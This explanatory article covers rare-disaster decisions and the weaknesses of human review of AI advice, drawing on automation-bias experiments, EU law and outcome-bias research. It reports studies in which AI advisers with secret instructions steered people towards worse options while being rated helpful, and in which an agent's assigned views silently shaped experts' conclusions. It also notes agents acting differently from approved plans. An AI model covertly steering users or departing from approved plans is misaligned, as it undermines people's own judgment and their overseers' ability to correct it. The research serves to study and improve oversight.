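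The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. He also had no human players for comparison. A contest that ends with a winner may reward escalation more than a real crisis does, so the games are weak evidence of what these models would advise a government to do. They are better evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another.

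### Specifying and testing the attitude

An instruction such as "be careful" doesn't tell a machine how much to pay for safety. The homeowner can specify her attitude as a set of choices instead. With $300,000, a possible loss of $200,000 and logarithmic utility, her software should follow these limits:

| Chance of a flood in a year | Expected loss | Most the software should pay for cover |
|---|---|---|
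| 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $329 |
| 1 in 100 | $2,000 | $3,278 |
| 1 in 20 | $10,000 | $16,035 |

She or the developer can then offer the software premiums just below and just above each limit. Software that maximises average wealth will wrongly refuse to pay $300 when the chance is 1 in 1,000. Software that insures at any price will wrongly pay $4,000 when the chance is 1 in 100. The test must use the real sums and the small probabilities, because a $10 gamble or a coin toss would not reveal these mistakes.

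The tester should repeat each question, reverse the order of the options, describe the premium as a loss and then as protection, and add a deadline. The choice should stay the same if the relevant facts do. She should also ask for the probability separately, as Sun's group asked for a danger rating, since a wrong purchase may come from a bad forecast. Some trials should have the software fill in an insurer's form in a safe copy of the real system, because it may act differently from how it answers questions.

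In a safer design, the AI model estimates the probabilities, and ordinary code uses them with a stored utility function to calculate the choice. The homeowner could then inspect and change the software's attitude to risk directly, much as a pathologist could have looked up the values in Pathfinder. This works only for decisions whose outcomes someone can list and score in advance.

She may still find that her stated attitude isn't the one she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, an agent could tell its user that the result had, say, a 20% chance of happening, and ask whether she still wants it to make such decisions. That works for a missed flight, but asking afterwards is too late for an uninsured flood. Before risking a loss that large, the software should show her the worst outcome and its probability. It should also ask her permission for any stake larger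 than those in its tests.

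## Making human review catch the machine's errors

Asking the homeowner for permission protects her only if she would refuse a bad request. If her software proposes dropping the flood policy and she approves without looking at the odds, she is no safer than if it had never asked. Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence themselves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

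### What review has to achieve

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two standards for successful review. The person and the machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the earlier test of a clinic's three arrangements, the doctor and the machine together did no worse than the doctor alone, but no better than the machine alone.

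Either standard can be too easy to meet. Almost any reviewer will do better than a machine that is always wrong, and most people will score higher with an excellent machine's help than without it. So a clinic should check both standards, both when the machine is working well and when it is working badly.

A reviewer improves on a machine's decisions only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This gets harder as the machine becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors for her to correct. Suppose she catches half of the machine's errors. If it errs in 10% of cases, she must wrongly overrule fewer than about 5.6% of its correct answers to improve on it. If it errs in 1% of cases, she must wrongly overrule fewer than about 0.5%.

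### A machine that stopped working

Schlicker's group tested both standards on 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had actually chosen its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

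Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, and these unaided answers didn't become significantly less accurate, so harder recordings or tiredness can't easily explain the fall.

In the first block, participants did worse than the machine. The machine was wrong in only one case in ten, so they must have made mistakes on between about a tenth and a fifth of the cases it got right. In the other three blocks, they did better than the machine but worse than people working unaided.

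After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants said without being asked that the machine had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said so. A machine that is always wrong about a yes-or-no question is as informative as one that is always right, so anyone who had noticed could have reversed its answers.

Participants' confidence in their own unaided answers fell before their trust in the machine did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. They also warn that real failures may be subtler than a slide to zero, and that doctors normally know more about a patient than one recording reveals. Subtler failures would probably be harder to notice, but the extra information could make individual mistakes easier to catch. The trial found no effect of experience, but with only 11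 experienced doctors it could have missed a moderate effect.

### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Earlier studies had shown that experts follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

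| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped, rather than because the wrong ones did harm. As Sánchez notes, the suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems that hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. But the participants were specialists doing a task from their own job, and even the most experienced were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion.

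A missing alarm can do as much damage. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as evidence that a scan was clear. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

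The problem also occurs in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that computers had wrongly read as showing an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. For half the physicians, the model's advice on three of the cases contained serious errors that had been inserted deliberately.

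According to the health newsletter AI-Rx, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained errors, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had AI and differed only in whether its advice contained errors, so the result doesn't support the newsletter's claim that exposure to AI caused the drop. All the physicians in the trial were trained, so it can't show whether the training helped.

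People may be bad at resisting advice from any source. In an experiment Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A second human opinion therefore doesn't solve the problem if the second doctor sees the machine's answer, or the first doctor's, before forming her own.

### Advice with no right answer

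Researchers could count the mistakes in these experiments because every task had a correct answer, but many high-stakes decisions depend on judgments that don't have one. The homeowner would pay up to $3,278 for flood insurance if she leaves her future earnings out of her wealth, but only $2,229 if she includes them, so she would buy the $2,500 policy only if she leaves them out. Software that builds in one of these assumptions without telling her makes the decision for her, and a reviewer looking for errors would find none.

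In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often experts leave such judgments to a machine. They asked 50 analysts trained to separate cause from coincidence in data to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The work involved four analytical choices, each with two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure productivity by crop per hectare or crop per dollar of operating costs. A coin toss secretly decided which option the agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

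The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin toss determined that option, so someone who ignored the agent would have matched it only half the time. The 86% rate is what we would expect if the analysts had followed the agent on 72% of the choices and made the other 28% independently, because 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86.

For the final recommendation, a separate coin toss shifted the analysts' choices by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But the agent could still influence the recommendation by influencing the steps that led to it. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

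When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, adds that none of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer thought for herself.

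It's harder to decide whether the analysts did anything wrong. When a question has a correct answer, relying well on advice means accepting it when it's right and rejecting it when it's wrong. Here, an analyst who heard a good argument for either crop per hectare or crop per dollar and adopted that measure made no mistake. The influence is visible only across many analysts, whose choices should not have depended on the coin toss if each was following her own judgment. The trial can't show whether they were persuaded or just went along.

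The trial exaggerates the problem in one way, because the researchers told the agent to take sides. But agents also favour some options without being told to. According to KIberblick, an agent with no assigned view chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. Ten analysts who use it may appear to reach the same conclusion independently when they all got it from the agent.

The analysts were also new to farming and worked with invented data, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. None of this could plausibly produce a gap as large as that between 86% and 50%, though experts working in their own field might defer less.

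Working without the agent might have been worse. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, states that 55% of analyses had serious flaws when people worked without AI, compared with 6% when they used it. The report doesn't explain how the researchers chose the people who worked without AI, so the comparison may not be fair. If the difference is even partly real, an organisation should keep using the agent and look for a way to prevent its preferences from deciding the result.

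Asking users whether they are satisfied won't reveal the influence either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or personal problems. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, yet about 79% to 87% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

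### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is to make the reviewer commit to an answer before she sees the machine's. She then has to look at the evidence and can't start from the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI.

In the heart-sound trial, however, participants who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the advice first. In the last block they did worse, scoring 52% against 65%. Their unaided answers had not become less accurate, but they abandoned better initial judgments after seeing the advice. Being contradicted repeatedly may have lowered their confidence, but the trial wasn't designed to test that.

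Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, according to KIberblick. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement made switching 53 percentage points more likely than its agreement did. In 77% of choices, though, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

When a doctor judges first, the clinic may therefore need a rule for what happens if the machine's answer differs. It could send every such case to another doctor who sees the evidence but neither answer. If the two doctors and the machine make independent errors and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. This takes far less work than having two doctors read every case, but it doesn't catch errors that the first doctor and the machine share. For decisions without a correct answer, Herdağdelen's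 group suggests that the agent ask for the person's view first or give the best case for each option, but the group hasn't yet tested either approach.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Developers often add explanations so that reviewers can check a machine's reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A fluent explanation may persuade a doctor without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones.

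The analysts' agent was persuasive in this way. Its explanations of its choices were good and honest, but they rarely included reasons a competent analyst might choose differently.

Explanations should help more when checking one takes less work than solving the problem again. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but she may have to repeat the whole diagnosis to find the flaw in a paragraph arguing for a rare disease. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI helps doctors find cancers on scans, while physicians given GPT-4 for difficult written cases scored 76%, barely above the 74% of those without it. Nobody has tested this idea directly, but it fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Instead of an essay in favour of dropping the policy, the homeowner's software should show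 her the flood probability, its source and the break-even figure of 1 in 131, so that she can quickly compare the two numbers.

Confidence scores can also direct attention to doubtful cases. Li and Steyvers' dot experiment showed that people do better when a machine is noticeably less confident in its wrong answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a display for physicians who use ChatGPT-5.1. The display gives the model's general accuracy, then uses colours to show its confidence in each answer.

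The colours are useful only if they stay accurate when the machine fails, and a broken system may still show green when it is wrong. The overall accuracy figure can also mislead, as the 96% may have done in the heart-sound trial. The display should give a recent accuracy figure for patients like the current one, with the date of the last check.

### Limiting the reviewer's workload

An AI agent can produce work faster than anyone can read it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to them. A reviewer who needs five minutes to check a case properly can check 72 in six hours. If the machine sends her 300 in that time, she has just over a minute for each, but the organisation will still record 300 reviews.

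One response is to ask the user for fewer, larger approvals. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes a Claude Code feature that shows the user a complete plan to edit and approve before the agent acts, instead of asking about every step. She can then concentrate on the strategy, where she is most likely to have a useful opinion. But Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, when the agent may act differently. The agent should therefore ask again just before any irreversible step, even if the user has approved the plan.

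Mitchell's group also recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and adding pauses at important points. These proposals come from a position paper that draws on older research into automation, and they may work less well with AI agents than with autopilots.

Organisations can also discourage careful review by judging people on how much work they finish. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and they completed less of the test. A manager who counted only completed tasks would have favoured the people who were more likely to be wrong. The study was small and people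 chose how much to delegate, so it can't show that delegation caused the errors.

A clinic can work out how many proper checks its reviewers have time for, then narrow the range of cases that the machine refers until the total fits. The drawback is that some doubtful cases will go unreviewed, but 72 proper checks will probably catch more errors than 300 hurried ones.

### Planting errors

The clinic also needs to know whether its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, but real mistakes may be too rare to show this. If the machine errs in 1 case in 200 and a doctor reviews 50 cases a day, she sees one error every four days on average, and nobody may ever discover the ones she misses. The clinic could add two old cases a day with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong advice, which would give it 20 test results after ten working days. The experiments on heart sounds, mammograms and faulty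 advice all measured reviewers in a similar way.

Twenty results give only a rough estimate. If the doctor catches 12 of them, her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The clinic must also make sure that a planted case can never affect a real patient's treatment.

Planting errors in a machine's advice might keep reviewers alert, but there seems to be little direct evidence that it improves the review of AI systems. It could also make reviewers too suspicious. Suppose a machine errs in 1% of cases, and planted errors raise the share a doctor catches from 50% to 70%. She then catches 2 more errors per 1,000 cases. But if she also wrongly overrules an extra 1% of the machine's correct answers, she adds about 10 mistakes, which does more harm than good, at least if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A clinic that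 plants errors should therefore also plant cases with correct advice and count how often reviewers wrongly overrule it.

### Watching the whole system

Even a careful doctor sees too few of the machine's decisions to tell chance errors from a faulty system. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sánchez cites a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been responding to those alerts one patient at a time without recognising how poor the model was.

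Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to monitor performance across many patients. In the heart-sound trial, counting mistakes would have been enough to show that the machine was less accurate than advertised. The advertised error rates implied about 93% accuracy on a set in which half the sounds were abnormal. The machine made 10 mistakes in the first 30 sounds, and a machine with 93% accuracy would make at least that many less than once in 40,000 such tests. Yet most participants never noticed the problem, even after ten more wrong answers.

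That count requires correct diagnoses, which may take months to arrive. A hospital can get an earlier warning by recording how often the machine disagrees with doctors' first judgments. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent of the machine's:

| Machine's accuracy | Cases where the doctor's first answer differs |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26% |
| 60% | 44% |
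| 50% | 50% |
| 0% | 80% |

If the machine's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, the number of disagreements in 100 cases would rise from about 26 to about 44, far more than luck would normally produce. So the hospital has good reason to collect the doctor's independent first judgments even if they don't improve individual decisions, because they show that something has changed even when she gives in to the machine every time.

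A rise in disagreement between doctors and the machine doesn't show which is at fault, since new or tired doctors would raise it too. The rate of disagreement can also stay steady while both get worse, for example if a faulty microphone causes both to make the same mistakes. The hospital still needs to check a random sample of cases against the true diagnosis, including some where everyone agreed.

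None of this would detect the one-sided advice that the analysts received, because there were no true answers to compare it with. An organisation could instead run the agent several times, tell it to favour different assumptions each time, and see whether the recommendation changes. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, says that before signing an analysis he wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under other assumptions. The homeowner can check this by asking for the answer with and without her future earnings. If the two answers differ, she should decide for herself whether to count those earnings.

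### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats human oversight as a main protection against harm. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to intervene in the system's operation.

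These duties don't yet apply. The European Commission proposed postponing Article 14, among other obligations (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*), and the final amendments are now in force. Obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

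The requirements concern what a reviewer is able to do, and the experiments suggest that this isn't enough. Every participant in the heart-sound trial could reject the machine's answer, and the physicians with 20 hours of AI training could ignore the language model completely. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them.

Sánchez also points out that a doctor who follows a machine's wrong advice may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects correct advice may be liable for ignoring available information. He cites a 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors who accept or reject a machine's advice to record a reason other than that it came from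 a machine. The record would be more convincing if it also included the judgment the doctor made before seeing the advice, because a doctor could take a good reason from the machine, as the analysts did from the agent.

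## Learning from outcomes when disasters are rare

A doctor who records her judgments can later compare them with what happened to her patients, and over many ordinary cases this should improve her judgment. Disasters are too rare for people to learn from them this way. If a homeowner raises her house and the river stays low, she won't find out whether the work was worth the money. Luck also affects outcomes, so a single result may not show whether a choice was sensible or careless.

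### Why protection looks like a waste

Because disasters are rare, people usually come to no harm when they risk one and see no benefit when they pay for protection. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, adds that good protection makes it even harder to learn its value, because it prevents the damage that would have shown why it was needed.

He illustrates this with a simple rule for learning by trial and error. Let *P*ₜ be the chance that someone puts up storm shutters in year *t*:

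*P*ₜ = α*P*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*x*ₜ₋₁

Here α measures how slowly she changes her habits, and *x* measures how strongly the previous year encouraged her to use shutters. It is 1 if a storm came and lower if she could only imagine one. Suppose storms come one year in five, α is 0.6, and *x* is 0.2 in a quiet year. Her chance of using shutters averages 36%. Starting from that average, a storm raises it to 62%, and three quiet years then lower it to 45%, 35% and 29%. Her chance rises and falls this way even if shutters are worth their cost every year.

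Real purchases show a similar pattern. Sales of new flood insurance policies in the United States rose 53% in the year after Hurricane Katrina, then fell back to their earlier level by 2008. But Meyer points out that frightened people may have bought too much cover and then corrected the mistake, so he ran an experiment in which he knew the best choice.

In the experiment, 203 students and staff at a university protected a simulated $50,000 home through three hurricane seasons. As each storm approached, they could buy limited protection cheaply or full protection for $2,500. Three players, drawn at random, could win up to $50 depending on their results. When full protection was the best choice, players bought it 33% of the time in the first season and 50% in the third. Even in the third season, their combined costs from damage and protection were 186% higher than they would have been under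 the best strategy.

Players who decided to protect their homes bought more protection if they had lost heavily in the previous storm. The losses their protection had prevented made no detectable difference to how much they bought, although the screen showed after every storm what they would have lost without it. Showing people the missing feedback was therefore not enough to make them use it. The players also had far more practice than a real homeowner, since they saw 10 to 14 storms a season.

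### The earthquake simulation

People can also learn the wrong lesson from damage they do see. Meyer and Hutchinson (2001), in *Bumbling geniuses*, describe an earthquake simulation in which people spent too much on protection that didn't work and too little on protection that did. Kunreuther, Meyer and Van den Bulte (2004), in *Risk Analysis for Extreme Events*, describe a simulation of this kind in which 109 students did the same.

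Each student had a house worth $40,000 and $10,000 in cash, which could earn interest or pay for improvements to the house. They played three ten-minute rounds with about five earthquakes in each. The damage from an earthquake was:

damage = damage to an unprotected house × (1 − *P* × *E*)

*P* is the share of the possible improvements that the student had bought, and *E* is how well they worked. The researchers set *E* at 0.1 in half the games and 1 in the others, without telling the students. For an earthquake that would do $20,000 of damage to an unprotected house, the formula gives:

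| Improvements bought | Damage if they barely work (*E* = 0.1) | Damage if they work fully (*E* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Half | $19,000 | $10,000 |
| All | $18,000 | $0 |

The best policy was to buy nothing in the first kind of game and everything in the second. On average, students bought between about 25% and 65% of the improvements, and they bought more when the improvements barely worked.

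Most students seem to have started with a modest amount of improvements and adjusted it after each earthquake. When the improvements barely worked, students suffered heavy damage, concluded they had bought too little, and bought more. When the improvements worked, students suffered light damage, concluded that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and saw no reason to buy more. The researchers inferred these explanations from the purchases and did not test them separately.

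A student could have answered the question by buying every improvement and waiting for one earthquake, but nobody did so in the first round and few did later. Students could also see their neighbours' improvements and damage, but this didn't correct the mistake. *An Experimental Analysis of Learning from Experience about Natural-Hazards* (Meyer and Kunreuther, 2005) found in two similar experiments that people copied their neighbours' spending and stopped experimenting too early.

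The homeowner could make either mistake about the valves in her drain. Light damage after high water might mean the valves worked or the water was not very high. She can tell which only by comparing her house with similar houses nearby that have no valves.

### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker could have known. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the information the decision maker had, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the person as more competent, when the result was good. Their first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of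 Decision Quality* and found the same bias.

Outcome bias is a particular problem for insurance. If the chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, a year's flood cover pays out nothing 99 times in 100, so it will nearly always look like a waste, even to someone who was right to buy it.

Results do deserve some weight when the probability is uncertain. Suppose the homeowner again thinks that 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 are equally likely to be the yearly chance of a flood. A flood in the first year should raise her confidence in 1 in 50 from 50% to about 91%, while a year without a flood should lower it only to about 49.5%. After 30 flood-free years it would still be about 37%, above the 31% at which the $2,500 policy becomes worth buying. If her wealth and the premium stayed the same, she would need about 44 flood-free years before she had good reason to drop the policy.

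### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

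In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability. If the river stops an inch below the homeowner's door and she feels like cancelling her policy, she can check that feeling by writing down her new estimate of the chance of a flood. If it is no lower than before, she has no new reason to cancel.

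The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people are more likely to protect themselves when the account of a near miss emphasises the harm it almost caused. So after a flood, it is more useful to report that the water came within an inch of the sockets than that the house stayed dry.

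Evidence from real storms is mixed. Many Floridians fled Hurricane Frances in 2004, found the damage lighter than they had feared, and ignored evacuation orders for Hurricane Jeanne three weeks later. But a study of two 1996 hurricanes, which Dillon cites, found that needless evacuations for the first played only a minor role in people's decisions about the second. In Meyer's simulation, near misses reduced protection only after the strongest kind of storm, and then only slightly.

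### How little a clean record shows

A machine that has never caused a disaster may be safe, or it may not have made enough decisions for one to show up. Suppose each decision independently has a chance *p* of failing. As with years without a flood, the chance of *n* decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

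*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 1,000 clean decisions, the upper bound is about 3 in 1,000. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a record. This doesn't mean that the true rate is probably that high.

The clinic can apply this to the patients its machine sends home. With the costs used earlier, a doctor should see any patient whose chance of disease is above about 0.33%. If the machine has sent home 500 patients and none had the disease, the rate could still be 0.6%, which is too high. After 1,000 such patients, the upper bound is 0.3%, just low enough. When a failure would be more costly, the record has to be much longer. If a failure costs $200,000, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 means an expected loss of $600 per decision, and the machine would need about 30,000 decisions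 without a failure to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000.

The bound is too optimistic if any of its assumptions fails:

- **Someone has to notice the failures.** If the clinic discovers only half of the missed cases, 1,000 apparently clean decisions are compatible with about 6 failures in 1,000.
- **The cases have to resemble future ones.** If only 20 of the 1,000 decisions involved a dangerous kind of case, the bound for that kind is about 14%.
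- **The decisions have to be independent.** A thousand insurance decisions in one dry year test the software against one year's weather.
- **The system has to stay the same.** After a major update, the clinic should start counting again unless it has good evidence that the new version behaves like the old one.

Other evidence, such as tests on planted cases, can justify more confidence than the record alone. But a manager who has only the record should ask how many of the cases in it could have ended in failure.

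### Evidence that contradicts the machine

Even with plenty of feedback, people may not learn that a machine is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians decided whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. They were told that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

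In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Experiment and AI label | Share treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
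| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The labels affected the evidence physicians saw as well as the ratings. In the first experiment, physicians left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. A shortage of untreated patients can't explain the results of the second experiment, where physicians left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw most of them recover.

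Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have reasonably deferred to a system they assumed someone had tested. This defends their treatment decisions better than their final ratings, which were supposed to describe the drug. Doctors in practice also know more about their patients and diseases than the participants did, and the experiments had no group that worked without labels. An earlier study with members of the public found the same pattern without attributing the labels to AI, so the cause may be trust in official-looking categories in general.

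### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on a machine may also lose the ability to manage without it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which followed 19 experienced endoscopists at several centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. If the drop was due to lost skill, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth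 of the patients in whom they would once have found one.

Critics doubt that the doctors had lost skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. Suppose doctors find them in 35% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell from two-thirds to just over a third, the overall rate would fall from about 28% to about 22% with no change in skill. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the instrument. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. With only 19 doctors, the study is weak evidence of how much skill regular AI use destroys, though it is a good reason to run better trials.

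*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines what a better trial should measure:

effect on skill = quality of unaided decisions after using the machine − quality of unaided decisions had the person never used it

To test whether working with AI reduces doctors' skill, a hospital could randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for six months and others to work without it, then test both groups unaided on the same cases. Lower scores in the AI group would indicate a loss of skill. Comparing the same doctors before and after they start using AI isn't enough, because they gain experience and their patients change.

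Laboratory studies mostly concern people who are still learning. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Weaker players may have asked for more help, which would explain some of the difference. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a review by the OECD, an intergovernmental research body, that found several studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, when they lost access. A hospital that trains junior doctors has to worry about doctors failing to learn skills as well as losing them.

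### Records, monitoring and practice

The simplest aid is to write down the decision before anyone knows the result. The homeowner's record might read: "Chance of a flood 1 in 100, could be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. Premium $2,500. Most I would pay, $3,278. I will reconsider if the survey changes the odds or the premium rises." If a year passes without a flood, the record keeps her from believing she always knew the river was safe. If she also records probabilities for many everyday events, she can use a scoring rule to check how accurate they are, which she can't do with a single flood forecast.

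She should then grade the decision separately from the result. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises staff who review cases to consider what was known at the time before giving feedback. A clinic could also remove the result from the file, so that the reviewer can judge only whether the doctor considered the main options, used a sensible probability and followed the patient's values. Someone else can compare predictions with outcomes across many cases. The clinic should also review some decisions that ended well, because a review of failures alone will miss careless decisions that turned out well by luck.

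When disasters are too rare to learn from, people can learn from a log of near misses. High water reaches the homeowner's drain about one year in ten, so she can expect it about three times in thirty years, probably without a flood. If she checks both valves each time, she may find one jammed long before both are. A clinic can log every case in which a doctor caught a dangerous recommendation just before acting on it. Each entry should describe what would have happened if the doctor had acted on the recommendation, and why the doctor didn't.

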